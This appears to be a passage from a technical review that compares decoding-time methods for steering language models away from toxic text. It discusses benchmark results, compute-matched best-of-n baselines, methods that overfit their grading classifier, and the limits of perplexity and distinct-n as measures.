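To narrow down a table like this, one can cross out any method that another matches or beats on every measure. This removes GeDi, which DExperts matches or beats throughout. MuCoLa and DExperts both remain, since MuCoLa has lower toxicity and perplexity but is slower and produces less varied text. PPLM remains only because its distinct-2 is slightly higher than that of DExperts, which doesn't count in its favor because a method that barely steers keeps nearly all of the base model's variety.

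Each row also shows a method at only one setting. Weng and colleagues chose how strongly to sharpen TRACE's training scores, while the copied baselines use their developers' settings. A fairer comparison would run every method at several strengths and plot toxicity against perplexity.

The times are only rough guides because they come from different papers and machines. TRACE's table lists PPLM's time as 40 times the base model's, but measurements by Krause and colleagues imply 52 times, and those by Liu and colleagues about 270.

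### MuCoLa and the guides on sentiment

Kumar and colleagues also compared MuCoLa with learned guides at writing positive text. GPT-2 Large continued 15 prompts 20 times each, and three classifiers scored the continuations. One was trained on film reviews, one on Yelp reviews of businesses and one on 15 datasets. The guides in the table and MuCoLa's single classifier were also trained on the film reviews. The last row adds a second classifier trained on Yelp reviews.

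| Method | Positive, film classifier | Positive, Yelp classifier | Positive, mixed classifier | Perplexity | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 46.7% | 47.7% | 61.3% | 38.6 | 78.7% |
| FUDGE | 67.6% | 63.0% | 79.3% | 10.3 | 94.0% |
| GeDi | 99.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 268.7 | 54.0% |
| DExperts | 91.2% | 83.4% | 95.4% | 55.4 | 81.6% |
| MuCoLa | 84.6% | 77.5% | 88.0% | 27.9 | 80.8% |
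| MuCoLa, two classifiers | 93.7% | 91.0% | 96.0% | 28.9 | 76.7% |

GeDi satisfied the constraint almost every time, but at this strength a separate classifier labeled nearly half its outputs ungrammatical. MuCoLa with two classifiers was slightly ahead of DExperts on sentiment and had much lower perplexity, but its outputs were less varied, with a distinct-2 of 0.77 compared with 0.89 for DExperts. With only 300 texts per method, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

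MuCoLa did less well on outputs of 50 tokens, which often ended in repetition. It also requires the length of the text to be specified in advance.

### SConE and best-of-ten

Ahmed and colleagues tested SConE, which estimates success from a draft and a classifier's gradient, on toxicity, sentiment and topic. They compared it with ordinary random sampling, beam search and best-of-10, but not with a learned guide.

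In the toxicity test, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters continued 400 openings, half of them toxic, ten times each. In the sentiment test, a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews had to write positive reviews from 600 short openings. The topic test used Llama again, with 300 openings on six topics, including politics, food and history. In the table, "lowest sentiment" is the score of the least positive of ten reviews, averaged over openings, and "on topic" is the share of examples for which at least 90% of outputs kept to the topic.

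| Method | Prompts with a toxic output | Perplexity | Lowest sentiment | Perplexity | On topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 37.25% | 12.2 | 0.13 | 21.2 | 86.2% | 6.2 |
| Beam search | 17.25% | 8.0 | 0.44 | 4.0 | 87.5% | 3.8 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.75% | 15.5 | 0.15 or 0.71 | 10.8 | 95.4% | 8.4 |
| SConE | 0.25% | 14.9 | 0.85 | 21.0 | 98.4% | 7.4 |

Best-of-10 already removed most of the toxicity. It left 11 of the 400 prompts with a toxic output, and SConE left one. Steering could improve topic only a little, because openings of 8 to 12 words had usually established the topic before steering began.

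The paper gives two different average lowest scores for best-of-10 on sentiment: 0.15 in the table, barely above random sampling, and 0.71 in the text. The higher figure is more plausible, because choosing the most positive of ten drafts with the same classifier that grades them should raise the score a great deal. If 0.71 is correct, SConE leads best-of-10 by 14 points instead of 69.

SConE had its clearest advantage when Ahmed and colleagues reversed the toxicity task and asked for toxic text. It produced at least one toxic output for 88% of harmless openings, compared with 37% for best-of-10. But its perplexity over the whole set of openings was higher, at 23.9 compared with 14.0.

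### Tests on newer models

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, avoided outdated scores by rerunning all the baselines and rescoring them with the current version of Perspective. They also introduced TIDE, a sampling-based method. It generates completions from slightly altered embeddings of the prompt, estimates which alterations lower the toxicity score, and moves the embeddings in that direction. It stops as soon as the completion's Perspective score is below 0.5.

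The main test used 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, with three completions each. The sampling temperature was 0.1, so sampling nearly always picked the model's most likely token. RAD (Reward-Augmented Decoding) is a learned guide that scores candidate continuations with a reward model, much as FUDGE does. The results are for GPT-2 Large.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic output | Perplexity |
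|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.2 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 25.0% | 7.5 |
| RAD, moderate strength | 0.209 | 12.0% | 5.5 |
| RAD, higher strength | 0.134 | 4.6% | 7.2 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.5 |

In this test, GeDi reduced toxicity far more than DExperts, the reverse of their order on the standard benchmark, possibly because the temperature was low. Saglam and Kalogerias found that another guide, SASA, had almost no effect at a temperature of 0.1 because the base model favored certain tokens too strongly for SASA's adjustments to overcome. At a temperature of 1, with 25 completions per prompt, SASA's higher strengths reduced average maximum toxicity from 0.912 to about 0.45. A ranking of guides at one temperature therefore may not hold at another.

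RAD at the higher strength beat GeDi on all three measures. On Llama 3.1 8B, RAD and TIDE had similar average maximum toxicity at nearly equal perplexity. RAD scored 0.194 at a perplexity of 5.19, and TIDE scored 0.184 at 5.21. RAD took 1.0 second per prompt, and TIDE took 9.0. Raising RAD's strength to the highest setting cut the share of prompts with a toxic output to 1% but raised perplexity to 30, compared with 3.5 without steering.

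These were all pretrained models that had not learned to follow instructions or refuse requests. Saglam and Kalogerias chose them because they are more likely to produce toxic text. Even so, there was little toxicity for steering to remove on ordinary prompts. On BOLD, a set of 23,679 openings for measuring bias, unsteered Llama 3.1 8B produced a toxic completion for only 0.3% of them.

Most evidence on instruction-tuned models concerns properties other than toxicity, sentiment and topic. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested 15 methods on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In its main comparison, no earlier decoding-time method and no learned adapter beat a simple change of temperature. The best adapter scored two percentage points below greedy decoding on one set of questions and almost six below on another. Truthfulness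 is a different problem from toxicity, but the result is a reason not to assume that gains on GPT-2 will carry over to instruction-tuned models.

### Matching the compute

None of the GPT-2 detoxification tables above includes best-of-n, but the reported times allow a rough comparison. MuCoLa takes at least 15 times as long as unsteered generation. In that time, the base model could write 15 drafts for each output, and a classifier could keep the least toxic one.

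Suppose a share q of the drafts for a prompt is toxic, and the classifier always agrees with the grader. Best-of-n then returns a toxic text only if all n drafts are toxic, which has a probability of q^n. The chance that at least one of 25 outputs is toxic is

1 − (1 − q^n)^25

| Toxic share of drafts | One draft | Best-of-3 | Best-of-15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
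| 10% | 93% | 2.5% | below 0.01% |
| 50% | almost 100% | 96% | 0.08% |
| 70% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 11% |

MuCoLa produced a toxic output for 8.8% of prompts. Best-of-15 would do as badly only if at least 7% of the prompts led to toxic text more than 60% of the time. This seems unlikely for prompts selected to be harmless, so best-of-15 would probably have done better, though an imperfect classifier would narrow the gap.

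For GeDi and DExperts, which take two to three times as long as the base model, the outcome depends on the prompts. Best-of-3 would remove nearly all the risk from a prompt that produces toxic drafts 10% of the time, but hardly any from one that produces them 50% of the time.

TRACE adds only about 10% to the generation time. Rejection sampling can also add little, because it redraws only the outputs that a classifier rejects. If the classifier rejects 5% of drafts for every prompt, redrawing adds about 5% to the generation time, plus the classifier calls, and the accepted texts follow the target distribution for that classifier exactly. For GPT-2 on the standard benchmark, about 1.2% of outputs would be toxic if all prompts were equally risky, and the average would be higher if the risk were concentrated in some prompts. This baseline is a more serious competitor to TRACE than most of the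 methods in its table. It would become less attractive for long texts, which are more likely to be rejected and take longer to redraw.

In SConE's tests, best-of-10 used much less computation than SConE. For a 25-token output, best-of-10 generates 250 tokens, while SConE drafts 250 tokens at every step, or 6,250 in total, before any revisions or classifier runs. Ahmed and colleagues report no timings, but the drafting alone generates as many tokens as best-of-250 would.

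The difference could explain much of SConE's lead in producing toxic text. If one draft in 1,000 is toxic, ten outputs from best-of-10 use 100 drafts and include a toxic one 10% of the time. Ten outputs from best-of-250 use 2,500 drafts and include one 92% of the time.

TIDE's table also lacks a baseline that samples as many completions as the method does. On GPT-2, each update uses nine completions and the average prompt needs about three updates, so a matched baseline would score nearly 30 ordinary completions and keep the best. These would have to be sampled at a higher temperature, since at 0.1 they would be almost identical.

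### Learning from the grader

A method that learns from the same classifier that grades it can lower its toxicity scores without making the text less toxic to a reader. If the classifier rates certain words as more toxic than they are, the method can lower its score by avoiding those words, while leaving in insults that the classifier fails to detect.

On GPT-2, TIDE left far fewer prompts with a toxic output than RAD did at the higher strength, because TIDE stops at the benchmark's threshold of 0.5. RAD's average maximum toxicity was lower, so TIDE's advantage depends closely on the grader's rule.

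Saglam and Kalogerias checked their results with a second scorer, the open-source classifier Detoxify. On GPT-2, TIDE's average maximum toxicity was 25% lower than RAD's at similar perplexity under Perspective, but only 6% lower under Detoxify. On Gemma 2 2B the lead shrank slightly, from 27% to 23%, and on Qwen3-4B it grew. The choice of scorer therefore doesn't fully explain TIDE's gains, although most of its lead over RAD disappeared on one of the four models.

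TRACE has a milder form of the same advantage. Its classifier was trained on Perspective's scores for GPT-2 continuations of prompts in the same collection, whereas MuCoLa's was trained on comments that people had labelled. Weng and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the Gemma outputs from 1 to 5, with 5 for no toxicity. Unsteered text scored 4.39, DPO 4.65 and TRACE 4.69. These ratings support the claim that both methods reduce toxicity, but the difference between the methods is much less impressive than the difference between 2% and 6% of prompts.

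The sentiment test shows a similar effect, even though the methods had no direct access to the grader. Unsteered text scored about the same under the film and Yelp classifiers. DExperts, trained on film reviews, scored 91.2% under the film classifier and 83.4% under the Yelp one, and MuCoLa with a film classifier scored seven points lower under the Yelp one. In SConE's tests, the classifier that steered the text also graded it, so the success rates measure how often the text passed that classifier and may overstate the change readers would notice.

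A second scorer is an easy safeguard if its training data and design differ from the first's. Human ratings are better evidence, particularly when the scores are close. People agree with Perspective's classification at the 0.5 threshold about 88% of the time, so differences of one or two percentage points may reflect Perspective's errors more than the text.

### Perplexity and dull text

Beam search had the lowest perplexity in all three of SConE's comparisons. Ahmed and colleagues attribute its low toxicity and perplexity scores to repetitive output.

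Human ratings also conflict with perplexity when the text is not obviously broken. Kumar and colleagues had models write sentences containing four or five given words and asked people to rate their fluency on a three-point scale.

| Method | Perplexity | Human fluency rating |
|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | 23.5 | 2.29 |
| NeuroLogic, a form of beam search | 28.6 | 2.53 |
| COLD, another gradient method | 55.0 | 2.07 |

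Perplexity correctly ranked COLD last but put the other two in the wrong order. In the detoxification test, people found MuCoLa and DExperts equally fluent, although in that paper MuCoLa had a perplexity of 29.9 and DExperts 38.2. They found MuCoLa's text more relevant to the prompt, but none of the automatic measures covers relevance.

Perplexity also depends on the reference model. With a larger model from the same family as the reference, unsteered Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 3.54 and Qwen3-4B had 4.28. When Saglam and Kalogerias used Qwen3-14B as the reference for both, the order reversed, with Llama at 4.46 and Qwen at 4.09. Changing only the temperature raised the perplexity of unsteered GPT-2 from 4.1 to 7.7. Values from different papers are therefore hardly comparable.

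A common remedy is to prefer the perplexity closest to the unsteered model's instead of the lowest. This is why Weng and colleagues struck out the low values for FUDGE and the reward-trained models as signs of repetition. But low perplexity doesn't prove that the writing is bad. GPT-4o-mini rated the fluency of DPO's text on Gemma at 3.94, higher than TRACE's 3.72 and the unsteered model's 3.76. It rated DPO's variety slightly lower, so the problem there seems to be that the outputs are too similar to each other, not that the sentences are clumsy.

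### Lost variety and lost coverage

Distinct-n detects some of this sameness but can understate it. DPO reduced distinct-2 on GPT-2 from 0.87 to 0.76, a seemingly moderate drop. Weng and colleagues also measured entropy, the average surprise of a continuation under the model that wrote it. It was 52.1 for unsteered GPT-2, 52.5 for TRACE and 39.5 for DPO. The drop from unsteered GPT-2 to DPO means that the effective number of different continuations fell by a factor of about 6,000 if entropy was measured in bits, or about 280,000 if it was calculated with natural logarithms.

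A model's output can have high entropy and still avoid a particular subject, dialect or group's names. The old Perspective scores show how a guide might learn to avoid them. Pozzobon and colleagues list harmless openings that Perspective once rated as toxic. One about an Indonesian football club called Semen Padang scored 0.87, and one about the mother of a man named Ajay Singh scored 0.84. Both scores later fell to 0.01. Words such as "black" and "white" were common among the roughly 10,000 openings that changed from toxic to non-toxic. The paper also cites earlier research finding that automatic toxicity detectors give higher scores to text from minority communities.

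Steering can magnify such errors. TRACE sharpens the scores it uses in training, so a harmless sentence that Perspective rates 70% likely to be toxic gets a target of about 0.004 for being acceptable. If the classifier learned that target exactly, such sentences would almost vanish from the output. The toxicity score would improve, and perplexity and distinct-n might hardly change.

Measuring the distance from the target distribution, as Zhao and colleagues do with KL divergence, would reveal lost variety. This should be fairly easy on the standard benchmark, because unsteered GPT-2 rarely violates the constraint and rejection sampling can supply exact samples for most prompts. Researchers can then compare how often particular names, topics and dialect features appear in those samples and in the steered text. But if the biased classifier that steers the model also decides which samples to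 accept, both sets will lack the same sentences. To find that loss, people have to judge a sample of the unsteered text themselves, then check how much of the text they consider harmless would still be written by the steered model.
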